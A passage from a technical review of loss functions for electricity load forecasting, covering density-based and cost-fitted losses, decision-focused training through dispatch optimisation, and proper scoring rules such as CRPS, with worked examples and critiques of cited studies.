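| 4,000 | 9.71 | 6.42 | 1.51 |

The fitted loss penalizes under-forecasts more than over-forecasts of the same size only when the error exceeds about 1,370 MW. It does so because large under-forecasts are rarer, and it takes no account of the cost of a shortage. Under the fitted density, an over-forecast of 3,000 MW is 6.7 times as likely as an under-forecast of the same size. For a single home, the long tail usually lies among the under-forecasts, so the same procedure would give large under-forecasts the gentler slope, which is the opposite of what someone worried about shortages would want.

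### Why the correct loss still targets the mean

Gibbs' inequality states that, when errors follow a density p, no other density q has a lower expected negative logarithm than p itself. The proof uses the fact that log t is never greater than t − 1. Taking expectations under p,

E[log(q(ε)/p(ε))] ≤ E[q(ε)/p(ε)] − 1 ≤ 0,

because the expectation of q/p is the area under q wherever p is positive, which is at most 1. Therefore

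E[−log q(ε)] ≥ E[−log p(ε)].

Suppose the load is its mean m plus an error ε, where ε has density p and mean zero. If the forecast is m + c, the forecast error is ε − c and the loss is −log p(ε − c). As a function of ε, p(ε − c) is p shifted by c, so it is also a density. By Gibbs' inequality, the expected loss is lowest when c = 0, so the best forecast is m.

This holds however skewed p is. For California, the steep slope for large under-forecasts pulls the forecast up, the more frequent large over-forecasts pull it down, and the two effects cancel exactly at the mean. A pinball loss with the same outer slopes and its corner at zero would instead target the 0.63 quantile.

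The benefit is therefore limited to precision, and for California it is small. If the errors are independent and follow the fitted density, the hyperbolic loss lowers the variance of a linear model's coefficients by about 11% compared with squared error, as would about 12% more data. If the model has 50 coefficients and a year of correlated hours carries as much information as about 460 independent ones, uncertainty in the coefficients adds roughly 11% to the mean squared error. The hyperbolic loss removes about a ninth of that, which lowers the mean squared error by a little over 1%.

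New York could gain more. If its errors follow the fitted density, minimizing absolute error would halve the variance of the coefficients. That gain would come from the heavy tails, since the fitted density has almost no skew.

### What a wrong density does

Squared error targets the mean whatever the distribution of the errors, but the hyperbolic loss is guaranteed to do so only when the errors follow the density it is derived from. If California's errors became Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the re-centred loss would put the forecast about 12 MW below the mean. If their skewness changed sign, as the asymmetry of Germany's errors did from year to year, the forecast would be about 48 MW too low.

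A bias of 48 MW adds only 0.3% to the mean squared error, so neither the benefit nor the risk is large here. But as the data set grows, the gain in precision shrinks while the bias remains. Squared error is therefore the safer choice when there is plenty of data and the shape of the errors is uncertain.

The damage is greater if the density mixes different kinds of hours. In the earlier example, the errors in calm and volatile hours have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and are skewed only when pooled. Suppose a modeller fits the pooled density perfectly, re-centres it and uses the resulting loss to retrain a model that can tell the two groups apart. The model then forecasts 0.25 too high on average in calm hours and 0.09 too low in volatile ones. With squared error, it would have no bias in either group.

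### Asymmetric Laplace errors and the missing term

The asymmetric Laplace density falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak, but at different rates. van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations*, write it in a form equivalent to

p(e) = (τ(1 − τ)/σ) exp(−ρ(e)/σ),

where ρ(e) is the pinball loss with weights τ and 1 − τ, and σ is a scale. The negative log-likelihood for one hour is

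log σ − log(τ(1 − τ)) + ρ(e)/σ.

If the modeller fixes τ and σ in advance, only the pinball loss affects the forecast, which targets the τ-quantile. If training also estimates τ, the loss needs the term −log(τ(1 − τ)), which penalises values of τ near 0 or 1. Without this term, training could reduce the pinball loss to zero by setting τ to 0 and forecasting less than every observed load.

For a given forecast, let A be the average shortfall and B the average surplus, each counting hours on the other side as zero. The likelihood is then highest when

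τ/(1 − τ) = √(B/A).

If the average surplus is 400 MW and the average shortfall is 100 MW, the loss is twice as steep for under-forecasts as for over-forecasts. As with the hyperbolic loss, the slope is gentler on the side with the larger errors.

Estimating τ also changes the model's target to the mode, because, as Van Eijk and Ghosh point out, the density peaks at zero error whatever the value of τ. They used the method to combine analysts' forecasts of company revenue. It was better than a regression for the mean at predicting whether revenue would be above or below expectations, and it beat the analysts' equally weighted average more often than that regression did. Those measures suit a revenue forecast, but the most likely load can be a poor basis for scheduling power stations.

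The result also depends on the errors following an asymmetric Laplace distribution. With the best τ and σ inserted into the likelihood, the best forecast minimises √A + √B. For five equally likely loads of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 160 MW, this sum is 4.47 at 90 MW, 5.34 at the median of 100 MW and 6.32 at the mean of 110 MW. The model therefore forecasts 90 MW, the lowest load, even though it is no more likely than the others. A modeller who wants the mean has to add the fitted density's mean error back to the forecast or train on squared error.

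### Skew-normal errors in Texas

The skew-normal distribution adds skew to a Gaussian. Its loss is z²/2 − log Φ(λz), where z is the centred and scaled error, λ sets the amount of skew, and Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution. Matching California's skewness of −0.44 takes a λ of about −1.95. For large errors, the loss curve then bends about 4.8 times as sharply on the under-forecast side as on the over-forecast side. The fitted distribution's excess kurtosis is only 0.29, against 0.92 in the data, so it understates the tails, and a few extreme hours can still have a large influence on training.

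In *Forecasting Short-term load using Econometrics time series model with T-student Distribution*, Chandrarathna, Edalati and Fourozan tabar (2020) fitted a seasonal time-series model with changing variance to hourly load data from 2011 to 2018. The data came from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. They fitted the model once with normal errors and once with skew-normal errors, and compared the forecasts for 11 November 2018. Despite the title, the model they describe uses a skew-normal distribution.

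The mean squared error, in the study's load units, was 4.20 with normal errors and 0.28 with skew-normal errors, a 15-fold reduction. Both models forecast too high in all 24 hours, by an average of 2.03 for the normal model and 0.46 for the skew-normal one. Once each model's average error is subtracted, the mean squared errors are 0.076 and 0.070. Subtracting a constant from the normal model's forecasts would therefore have achieved almost all of the improvement, and one day of data is too little to tell whether the remaining difference is real.

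### Losses that adapt to the current errors

Some losses use the errors that arise during training instead of fitting a density first. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-end Building Load Forecasting Framework with Patch-based Information Fusion Network*, recalculate the spread for every batch, the small group of hours that training uses for one step. If s is the standard deviation of the errors in the batch, the weight is w = exp(−|e|/s) and the loss is

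w·e²/(1 + e²/c²) + (1 − w)·log(1 + |e|/c),

where the modeller chooses the scale c. Small errors get a nearly quadratic penalty, while the penalty for large ones grows only logarithmically.

This loss adapts to the spread of the errors but not to their skewness, because it treats positive and negative errors alike. It also has no matching probability density, because exp(−loss) falls too slowly to have a finite integral. For very large errors the gradient approaches zero, so a real peak that the forecast badly misses has little influence on training.

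Fan and colleagues tested the loss on a college dormitory and an office building. Training with it instead of MSE lowered the mean squared error by 57% for the dormitory, from 14.7 to 6.3 kW², and by 33% for the office, from 59.4 to 39.7 kW². But each test covered only 100 hours. The version trained on MSE also did worse than a simpler recurrent network on both buildings (14.7 against 8.9 kW² for the dormitory). Its training may have gone badly, in which case the comparison overstates the benefit of the new loss.

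### Changing variance instead of skew

A Gaussian likelihood can also let the variance change from hour to hour. The network outputs a forecast ŷ and a standard deviation σ for each hour, and the loss is log σ + e²/(2σ²). For a flexible model, the best ŷ is still the conditional mean, whatever the shape of the errors, because dividing by σ² changes an hour's weight but not the forecast that minimizes its expected squared error. A skewed likelihood doesn't guarantee that the best ŷ is the conditional mean.

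Cataldo tested such losses with his Halo method, which adds an estimate of the spread to an existing network. He applied it to three networks and five electricity price markets, using Gaussian likelihoods for two networks and a Laplace likelihood for the third. The point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the average MSE fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network. Extra tuning does not explain all of the improvement, because one network kept its original settings in a separate test and still improved in nine of ten comparisons. However, the data were prices, which can behave quite differently from load.

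In contrast, Madhusudhanan, Klötergens and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows for Mean-Preserving Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, found that a network was more accurate when it learned the mean first, on squared error, and then the spread, than when it learned both together. Learning the mean first lowered the normalised absolute error by about 3% to 10% on data from electricity transformers, exchange rates and solar power.

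The weighting may partly explain the disagreement. In an ordinary Gaussian likelihood, an hour with three times the usual standard deviation has one-ninth of the usual weight, so the network can fit poorly in the hours that are hardest to forecast. Cataldo's Gaussian version reduces the weight of such an hour only to one-third. Learning the mean first avoids the problem but loses any precision gained from weighting.

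Modelling the variance can remove some of the apparent need for a skewed loss, and in the example of calm and volatile hours it removes all of that need. Madhusudhanan and colleagues also tried a version that allows asymmetric errors. It scored best in more comparisons than the symmetric version did, but mostly by insignificant margins, and they recommend it only when computing power is plentiful or the errors are genuinely asymmetric.

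Before designing a loss, load forecasters can check how much skewness remains after they subtract the average error for each type of hour and divide the result by the predicted standard deviation. Much of the skewness may disappear for a large grid, but it probably won't for a single home.

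## Fitting a loss to the cost of errors

A cost-fitted loss penalises each forecast error according to what it costs the people who rely on the forecast. A large customer can read some of these costs from its electricity contract. A grid operator usually has to simulate them, because they depend on which power stations are running and how much their output can change. Models trained on such losses have often made larger errors on average than models trained on MSE, but led to lower costs. The reported savings range from under 1% to 31% of total cost, and the largest depends on an assumed price for electricity that customers wanted but did not receive.

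### Simulating the cost of an error

Zhang, Wang and Hug set out a complete method in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*. They define the cost of an error as

C(ŷ) − C(y),

where C(y) is the cost of running the grid when the operator knows the load in advance. C(ŷ) is the cost when the operator plans for the forecast and then has to correct the plan.

They calculate both costs on a standard test network with 30 buses, the points where power lines meet. It has six generators, three batteries and 21 loads. A first optimisation model schedules the generators for the next 24 hours at the lowest fuel cost, which is the sum of

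aⱼp² + bⱼp + cⱼ

over all generators and hours, where p is the output of generator j. The schedule has to respect limits on each generator's output, on how fast that output can change, and on how much power each line can carry. A second model then adjusts the schedule to the actual load. Generators can move only as far as their reserve allows, and the batteries can make up the difference at a price.

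Zhang, Wang and Hug ran 10,000 simulated forecasts through these models. They spread the forecasts for each hour evenly from 10% below the actual load to 10% above it. Real errors cluster around zero, but an even spread gives enough data on large errors to estimate their cost. They expressed each result as a percentage of C(y), the cost with a perfect forecast.

The simulation leaves out two costs that the paper's introduction mentions. All six generators are always on, so an over-forecast never leads to starting an unneeded one. The batteries and reserves can together cover the largest error, and the published equations have no term for disconnecting customers, so an under-forecast never causes a blackout. Leaving out start-ups understates the cost of over-forecasts, and leaving out blackouts understates the cost of under-forecasts, so the simulated asymmetry could be too large or too small.

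### From simulated costs to a loss function

The loss is a function of the relative error, r = (y − ŷ)/y, which is positive for under-forecasts. The same relative error can have different costs in different simulations, so Zhang, Wang and Hug first fit a smoothing spline s(r) to the results, a curve made of cubic pieces that follows the data without reproducing every bump.

This spline can have as many pieces as there are distinct data points, which makes it awkward to use in training. They therefore approximate it by a function L made of K straight pieces. The gap between the two satisfies

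‖s − L‖₂ ≤ (∫ |s″(r)|^(2/5) dr)^(5/2) / (√120 · K²),

where the left side is the square root of the integrated squared gap and s″ is the second derivative of the spline. Doubling the number of pieces divides the upper limit by four, so a modeller can choose a tolerance and calculate how many pieces it requires. For example, suppose the cost follows s(r) = 40r², so that a 10% error adds 40% to the cost. Six pieces between −10% and +10% then keep the root-mean-square gap to about 0.8 percentage points.

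The pieces should be shorter where the curve bends more. To place the breakpoints, Zhang, Wang and Hug calculate

F(r) = ∫ from r_min to r of |s″(x)|^(2/5) dx, divided by the same integral over the whole range.

The breakpoints go where F equals 1/K, 2/K and so on. Where the second derivative is 32 times as large, there are four times as many breakpoints per unit of error.

The slope of L jumps at each breakpoint. To make the loss differentiable, they replace each corner with a short piece of a parabola, much as the Huber loss does at zero. Suppose the breakpoint lies at r₀, where the loss is L₀, and the slopes to its left and right are a and b. Within a distance δ of the breakpoint, the rounded loss is

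L(r) = (b − a)/(4δ) · (r − r₀)² + (a + b)/2 · (r − r₀) + δ(b − a)/4 + L₀.

This parabola has the same height and slope as the straight pieces where it meets them.

For example, suppose each 1% of over-forecast adds 2% to the cost and each 1% of under-forecast adds 5%. With r in percentage points, the slopes are a = −2 and b = 5, and the corner is at r₀ = 0 and L₀ = 0. Rounding it over δ = 0.5 gives

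L(r) = 3.5r² + 1.5r + 0.875.

| Relative error r (%) | Loss with the corner | Rounded loss | Slope of the rounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2 |
| −0.21 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| +0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 |

The rounded loss is lowest at an over-forecast of 0.21%, or 64 MW on a load of 30,000 MW, because the parabola averages the two unequal slopes. This shift is proportional to δ and matters little when typical errors are several per cent. Rounding is optional in practice, since neural networks train well enough on the pinball loss despite its corner.

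Training then works as with any other loss, and the gradient with respect to the forecast is −L′(r)/y. Since the cost is a percentage of each hour's ideal cost, training minimises an average percentage instead of a total in dollars. An error that adds 10% to the cost counts the same in a cheap night hour as in an expensive evening hour.

### Results on the 2007 test data

Zhang, Wang and Hug used load data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012, training on 2004 to 2006 and testing on 2007. They fitted a linear regression and a neural network with three hidden layers, each with 1,019 inputs built from calendar and temperature data.

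They compared MSE with three losses fitted to the cost of errors. The two-slope loss has one straight line for under-forecasts and another for over-forecasts. The daily loss is a single curve fitted to the simulated costs of all 24 hours, and the hourly loss has a separate curve for each hour. In the table, "extra cost" is the average cost of errors as a percentage of the cost with perfect forecasts.

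| Model | Loss | Extra cost (%) | MAPE (%) | Share of forecasts too high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | MSE | 24.04 | 5.77 | 49.19 |
| Regression | Two-slope | 23.57 | 6.04 | 54.91 |
| Regression | Daily | 23.31 | 5.94 | 52.67 |
| Regression | Hourly | 21.59 | 5.89 | 53.50 |
| Neural network | MSE | 22.27 | 5.36 | 51.51 |
| Neural network | Two-slope | 21.89 | 5.75 | 58.41 |
| Neural network | Daily | 21.64 | 5.68 | 54.20 |
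| Neural network | Hourly | 19.21 | 5.49 | 54.25 |

For the neural network, the hourly loss cut the extra cost by 13.74%, although the percentage error rose from 5.36% to 5.49%. Total cost fell by only 2.5%, from about 122.3 to 119.2 on a scale where a perfect forecast costs 100.

The two-slope loss cut the network's extra cost by only 1.71%, which is unsurprising because the simulated costs seem only mildly asymmetric. With this loss, the network's forecasts were too high in 58.4% of hours, as a pinball loss would produce if under-forecasts cost about 1.4 times as much as over-forecasts. If errors were Gaussian, fitting the loss to that ratio would save about 2%.

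Replacing the regression with the more accurate neural network, with both trained on MSE, lowered the extra cost by 7.4%, while the two-slope and daily losses each saved at most about 3% in either model.

### Separate models for each hour

Zhang, Wang and Hug trained 24 models for the hourly loss, one for each hour of the day, but a single model for the daily loss. They do not say whether the MSE benchmark was one model or 24. If it was one, the 13.74% reflects both the new loss and the use of 24 models instead of one.

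The hourly networks' extra cost was 11% lower than the daily networks', although the two forecast too high almost equally often, in 54.25% and 54.20% of hours. A stronger overall tilt towards over-forecasting therefore does not explain the hourly loss's advantage. The daily loss accounted for 0.63 percentage points of the total 3.06-point improvement. The other four-fifths came from switching to hourly losses and separate models.

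Some of the 11% fall in extra cost probably came from using separate models, which also had a lower percentage error than the daily model (5.49% against 5.68%). But that 3% improvement in accuracy seems too small to explain the whole fall. The hourly curves may have helped by biasing the forecasts more in expensive hours, or by penalising large errors more accurately. The two-slope loss also varied with the time of day but saved little, so different slopes for different hours are not enough on their own.

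Training 24 separate models on MSE would show how much of the gain comes from the cost-fitted loss. Without that comparison, the 13.74% is best treated as an upper estimate of the loss's contribution.

### Earlier penalties and an open package

Researchers had derived losses from costs before, but found them hard to use with ordinary training methods. Zhang, Wang and Hug describe two examples. Kebriaei, Araabi and Rahimi-Kian (2011) used an asymmetric monetary penalty for day-ahead forecasts, and Wang and Wu (2017) derived a loss from simulated unit commitment.

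Neither penalty was differentiable, so both teams trained their networks with genetic algorithms, which need no gradient. These algorithms keep a population of candidate parameter sets and repeatedly combine and alter the best ones. The search becomes difficult with many parameters, and Zhang, Wang and Hug's network has over five million. Wang and Wu also averaged the error over 24 hours, so the average doesn't show whether an error came at a cheap or an expensive time.

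Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the newer method easier to reuse with an open software package, presented in *Benchmarks and Custom Package for Energy Forecasting*. One function turns pairs of errors and costs into a piecewise linear loss. Users can leave the loss's corners sharp or round them over a tiny distance, with δ = 0.000001.

The package includes costs simulated on the same 30-bus network, and the main experiments use the curve for hour 8. In Zhang, Wang and Hug's simulation, errors cost little between hours 7 and 12 but a lot between hours 15 and 19, so a loss based on hour 8 is likely to penalise evening errors too little. Wang and colleagues also applied this loss to data from individual buildings, whose owners do not pay the balancing costs of a grid with six generators.

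They tested a combination of this loss and MSE on three networks. The cost measure fell for two of the networks and rose for the third, so they concluded that the benefit depends on the network's architecture. A lower value would show only that a model had learned the simulated cost curve, not that the buildings in the data would have lower bills.

### Losses based on electricity tariffs

Some customers can calculate the cost of an error without simulating a grid. A large factory may have to contract for a certain capacity and pay for all of it, even if some goes unused. If its demand exceeds that capacity, it pays a higher rate for the excess.

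Suppose capacity costs $10 per kW each month and any excess costs $30 per kW. If the factory contracts for c and its highest demand is d, it pays

10c + 30 × max(d − c, 0).

Another kilowatt of contracted capacity costs $10 and saves $30 if demand exceeds the contract, so it is worth buying as long as the probability of that is above one-third. The best contract is therefore the 0.67 quantile of the month's highest demand, and a pinball loss that weights under-forecasts twice as heavily as over-forecasts would target it.

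*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Contract Capacity Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives several losses from the pricing rules for high-voltage customers in Taiwan and uses them to train LSTMs on data from a large electronics manufacturer. These losses lowered electricity costs by 0.88% to 2.42% compared with a symmetric loss. The savings are modest and come from one company, but they are based on prices it actually pays.

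Capacity charges in electricity contracts often depend on the highest demand over a period, so an error in an ordinary hour may not affect the charge. A loss that treats each hour separately can miss this. *Deep Learning-Based Approaches to Optimize the Electricity Contract Capacity Problem* uses a quantile loss to predict maximum consumption. One of its approaches forecasts load with an LSTM, then uses the forecast to choose the contract.

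### Training through the dispatch problem

Even an hourly cost curve penalizes all errors of the same relative size in a given hour equally. Their actual cost may also depend on the load, the state of the batteries and whether a power line is full. In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, Xu and Teng (2026) argue that no simple mapping from errors to costs can represent this dependence.

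Decision-focused learning puts the operator's optimisation problem inside the training loop. For each training day, the model forecasts the load and a solver finds the best schedule for that forecast. A second solver then corrects the schedule using the actual load. The loss is the resulting cost, so the modeller doesn't need to fit a cost curve.

Training needs to know how a small change in the forecast would change that cost. Take two generators that together supply a forecast load ŷ. Generator A costs 0.01p² dollars an hour to run at p megawatts, and generator B costs 0.03p². The cheapest schedule gives them equal marginal costs, so

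0.02p_A = 0.06p_B and p_A + p_B = ŷ.

A therefore supplies 75% of the load and B 25%. If the forecast rises by 1 MW, A's schedule rises by 0.75 MW and B's by 0.25 MW. For a load of 1,000 MW, the last megawatt-hour costs $15.

Now suppose A can produce at most 600 MW. B has to supply the other 400 MW, and the last megawatt-hour costs $24. If the forecast rises by 1 MW, B now supplies all of the increase because A has reached its limit.

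Larger problems work the same way. Their solution satisfies a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and differentiating these gives a linear system for the change in the schedule. Xu and Teng make this system smaller by removing limits that do not currently bind. If the loss depends only on the lowest possible cost, there is no need to solve the linear system, because the solver has already calculated the cost of the last megawatt-hour.

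*The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) uses this shortcut for wind and solar forecasts in a single period, and adds a penalty for the difference between the schedule and the actual outcome. Load forecasting needs some term of this kind, because without one the forecast with the lowest planned cost would be zero load.

Xu and Teng test another way of avoiding that problem. They penalise the squared difference between the planned cost under the forecast and the planned cost under the actual load. This speeds up training but measures the cost of errors poorly, because it treats a plan that is $1,000 too cheap like one that is $1,000 too expensive and ignores the cost of correcting either. Their other version trains on the cost after redispatch, which is closer to what an operator pays.

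They tested both versions on a 118-bus network with 34 generators, ten wind plants and ten solar plants, scheduling 24 hours at once. The earlier studies they list used networks of at most 14 buses. With a fast solver, one pass through 255 training days took about 10 minutes for the version with redispatch, versus 39 minutes for the fastest setup of an existing package. The tests show that this training is feasible on a larger network, but because they mainly compare solvers, they don't establish how much it saves over MSE.

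### The same error with two grid connections

Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, compare costs with those of a model trained on MSE. They studied a microgrid at the Politecnico di Milano with solar panels, a battery and electric-car charging. The charging data came from a workplace car park and were scaled to a maximum of 25 kW.

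The microgrid has to set its battery schedule a day ahead. On the day, it can change how much power it buys or sells, curtail solar output, or leave some load unserved. The researchers set the penalty for unserved load at €4 per kWh, while electricity from the grid cost €0.229 per kWh on average. They trained recurrent networks to forecast load and solar output, first on MSE and then on the cost of running the microgrid.

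The table gives results for 64 test days, using forecasts of both load and solar output. The two cases differ only in how much power the microgrid can exchange with the main grid.

| Grid connection | Final training loss | Total cost (€) | MAE of load forecast (kW) | Unserved load (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW | MSE | 1,887 | 1.95 | 20.4 |
| 40 kW | Operating cost | 1,815 | 2.41 | 0 |
| 18 kW | MSE | 2,859 | 1.95 | 279.4 |
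| 18 kW | Operating cost | 1,984 | 2.10 | 33.5 |

Training on operating cost saved 3.78% with the larger connection and 30.60% with the smaller one. With perfect forecasts, the smaller connection would have raised costs by only 1%, so nearly all the difference comes from forecast errors.

The cost of a forecast error can depend heavily on the connection's capacity. Suppose the sun isn't shining, the battery is scheduled to be idle, and the load is 20 kW instead of the forecast 10 kW. A 40 kW connection can supply all of it at the normal price, but an 18 kW connection leaves 2 kW unserved, which costs €8 over an hour. If the forecast is 5 kW and the load is 15 kW, the error is again 10 kW, but both connections can supply the full load. A loss that depends only on the error in kilowatts has the same value in all these cases.

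The size of the saving depends heavily on the €4 penalty. With the smaller connection, training on cost avoided 246 kWh of unserved load, worth €983 at that price. The total saving was €875, so other costs rose by about €108. With the same forecasts and schedules, the saving would disappear if unserved load cost less than about €0.44 per kWh, which is nearly twice the average purchase price. The finding that training on cost saves money is therefore more robust than the 30.60% figure.

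Most of the benefit came on difficult days. With the larger connection, the cost-trained forecasts were cheaper overall but on only 37.5% of days, so the saving could be quite different over another 64 days. Saleptsis and colleagues did not test a pinball loss or a simple upward adjustment, either of which might have prevented much of the unserved load.

Their optimisation problems are linear, which can make training less reliable. The solution of a linear problem may stay at one corner of the feasible region and then jump to another when the forecast changes slightly. Xu and Teng warn that gradients may then not be unique, which can prevent training from converging. They use quadratic costs in their own tests.

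### Neighbouring hours and changing prices

The cost of an error can also depend on earlier errors. If the load exceeds the forecast all afternoon, the batteries may be nearly empty by the evening, when another under-forecast would be expensive. Zhang, Wang and Hug give depleted batteries as one reason errors cost more from hour 15 onwards in their simulation.

They appear to draw each hour's error independently, so under-forecasts and over-forecasts often cancel, whereas real errors persist from hour to hour. If errors in neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically, the total error over five hours has about twice the standard deviation that independent errors would give. The batteries then have to absorb much larger swings, so the simulated costs may be too low. Simulating whole days of realistic errors would help, but a separate loss for each hour would still average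 over different battery levels. Training through a full day's schedule can account for the links between hours, as long as the optimisation problem represents the batteries correctly.

The simulation also used a typical day's load, so the curve for hour 19 is the same in a heatwave as on a mild evening. To correct this, the modeller would need separate curves for different conditions or a loss that takes the state of the grid as an input, not more simulated forecasts for that day.

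Prices can change after training too. When the cost asymmetry is small and unstable, biasing the forecast in the wrong direction can add more cost than the correct bias would save. Suppose a forecaster uses the 0.584 quantile because under-forecasts cost 1.4 times as much as over-forecasts. With Gaussian errors, this saves about 2% compared with forecasting the mean. If the cost ratio later reverses, the same forecasts cost about 7% more than forecasting the mean would.

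A model trained on costs also has to be retrained when a tariff changes or a new power line relieves congestion. Its forecasts may not suit other users, because a retailer and a grid operator can face different costs for the same error. Keeping the forecast neutral and adjusting the decision instead avoids both problems, but requires a good estimate of the range of possible loads.

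## Losses for probabilistic load forecasts

A loss for probabilistic forecasts compares a whole predicted distribution with the actual load. If the loss is proper, the true distribution has the lowest expected loss, even if it is skewed, and regardless of what errors cost. Some weights and penalties preserve this property, while others lead a model to predict a distribution that is too wide or too high. A user for whom forecasting too low and too high have different costs can keep the forecast and choose a suitable quantile from it, if the forecast is accurate at that quantile.

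### Proper scoring rules

Write F for the forecast distribution, G for the true one and S(F, y) for the score when the load is y, with lower scores better. The score is proper if, when the load Y follows G,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every forecast F.

It is strictly proper if G is the only forecast that reaches the minimum. Load forecasters mostly use three scores.

- The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. This is the negative log-likelihood of one observation, and Gibbs' inequality shows that it is proper.
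- The summed pinball loss adds up the pinball losses of several forecast quantiles. The true quantile minimises each term, so the true quantiles minimise the sum. It can't distinguish between two distributions that share those quantiles.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, where F(z) is the forecast probability of a load at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the load was at or below z and 0 otherwise.

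At any threshold z, the expected value of the squared term in the CRPS is (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)). The forecast affects only the first part, which is zero when F(z) = G(z), so the CRPS is proper too. It is measured in megawatts and equals the absolute error for a point forecast.

Training on any strictly proper score recovers the true distribution if there is enough data and the model can represent that distribution. But Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that models are rarely specified correctly in practice, and that different proper scores then lead to different forecasts.

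### CRPS as twice the integrated pinball loss

Let q be the forecast's τ-quantile and y the load. The pinball loss is τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q. This equals the integral of a constant weight over all thresholds z between q and y, where the weight is τ in the first case and 1 − τ in the second.

Now integrate over all τ from 0 to 1, one threshold at a time. A threshold z below y counts for every quantile that lies below z, meaning every τ less than F(z). It therefore contributes

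∫ from 0 to F(z) of τ dτ = F(z)²/2.

A threshold above y counts for every τ greater than F(z) and contributes

∫ from F(z) to 1 of (1 − τ) dτ = (1 − F(z))²/2.

The CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. Twice the average pinball loss over the 99 percentiles is a good approximation. With fewer quantiles, *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* interpolates linearly between their losses, setting the loss to zero at levels 0 and 1, and integrates the result.

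### One high load and two forecasts

Suppose two forecasts for an evening hour both have a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 1,300 MW. One is Gaussian. The other is an asymmetric Laplace distribution with a skewness of about 1.5, which peaks at 29,300 MW and has a scale of 1,200 MW above the peak and 500 MW below it. The load turns out to be 33,900 MW, three standard deviations above the mean.

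The table shows both forecasts' scores on this load, and their average scores over many such hours if the skewed distribution is the true one. The pinball row is the sum of the losses for the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles.

| Score | Gaussian, this load | Skewed, this load | Gaussian, average | Skewed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 12.59 | **11.27** | 8.59 | **8.44** |
| Summed pinball (MW) | **4,517** | 4,636 | 945 | **915** |
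| CRPS (MW) | **3,168** | 3,263 | 692 | **674** |

The skewed forecast assigned this load 3.7 times the density that the Gaussian did, so its logarithmic score is better, but its CRPS is worse. For a load this far into the tail, the CRPS is roughly the distance from the load to the forecast mean, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. Both forecasts have the same mean, but draws from the Gaussian lie slightly further apart, so its CRPS is lower.

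The true distribution necessarily has the best average on all three scores. The chance of a load above 33,900 MW is 1.5% under the true distribution and 0.13% under the Gaussian, yet the true distribution's CRPS is only 2.6% better. Someone who cares about rare shortfalls could easily overlook a difference of that size in a table of CRPS values.

### Letting location, spread and skew vary

Distributional regression predicts all the parameters of a distribution from the inputs, instead of predicting the mean and adding a fixed error distribution. In *Scalable visualisation methods for modern Generalized Additive Models*, Fasiolo, Nedellec and colleagues (2019) built such a model for half-hourly load on the UK grid from January 2011 to June 2016.

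They started with a Gaussian model whose spread was constant. Its errors had heavy tails and a negative skew, as California's did, and varied more in winter than in summer. They then moved to the sinh-arcsinh distribution, which bends a Gaussian variable Z into a skewed one. In the version they used,

load = μ + σ · sinh(arcsinh(Z) + ε),

where μ sets the location, σ the spread and ε the skew. If ε is 0, the load is Gaussian. If σ is 1,000 MW and ε is −0.2, the median is 201 MW below μ. The quantiles that match two standard deviations of Z are 1,590 MW above μ and 2,490 MW below it, so the lower side, measured from the median, is 28% longer.

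Each parameter has its own formula, a sum of terms that the model fits to the data:

- μ depends on the weekday, holidays, the load 24 hours earlier, a long-term trend, and smooth curves for temperature and time of year that change with the half-hour of the day;
- log(σ − b), where b is a small constant, depends on the weekday, holidays, the half-hour, the time of year and a slowly changing average of temperature, which allows for the time buildings take to warm up or cool down;
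- ε depends on the weekday, holidays and the half-hour.

In this model, the weather affects the location and spread of the distribution, while the skew depends only on the calendar and the time of day. The researchers fit it by, in effect, minimising the logarithmic score plus penalties that keep the curves smooth.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the negative log-likelihood plus twice the number of parameters, fell from 1.68 million to 1.62 million when the spread could vary, and to 1.608 million with the sinh-arcsinh distribution. Varying the spread improved the AIC about five times as much as adding skew. These figures come from the data used for fitting, and the AIC treats neighbouring half-hours as independent, so they don't show how much better the forecasts would be in a new year.

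The fitted spread peaks around 8 a.m., probably because of a weakness in the formula for μ. That formula moves the whole daily curve up or down for each weekday but can't change its shape, and Sunday's curve differs most from a working day's at that time. A spread or skew term can absorb mistakes in the mean, and a better formula for the mean might make that term unnecessary. Even the final model fitted poorly in the lower tail, and some groups of errors had more than one peak.

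Neural networks can also predict distributions that are skewed or have several peaks. *Probabilistic electric load forecasting through Bayesian Mixture Density Networks* (2020) does this with networks that predict the weights, means and variances of a mixture of Gaussians. A distribution with several peaks suits household load because an appliance is either on or off.

### Ten years of load in three markets

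*From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions* (Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2026) compares distributional regression with the main alternatives on hourly load from Germany, Poland and New England. The data run from January 2016 to December 2025, and the test period covers the last 1,831 days. At 9 a.m. each day, every method predicted 99 percentiles of load for each hour of the next day.

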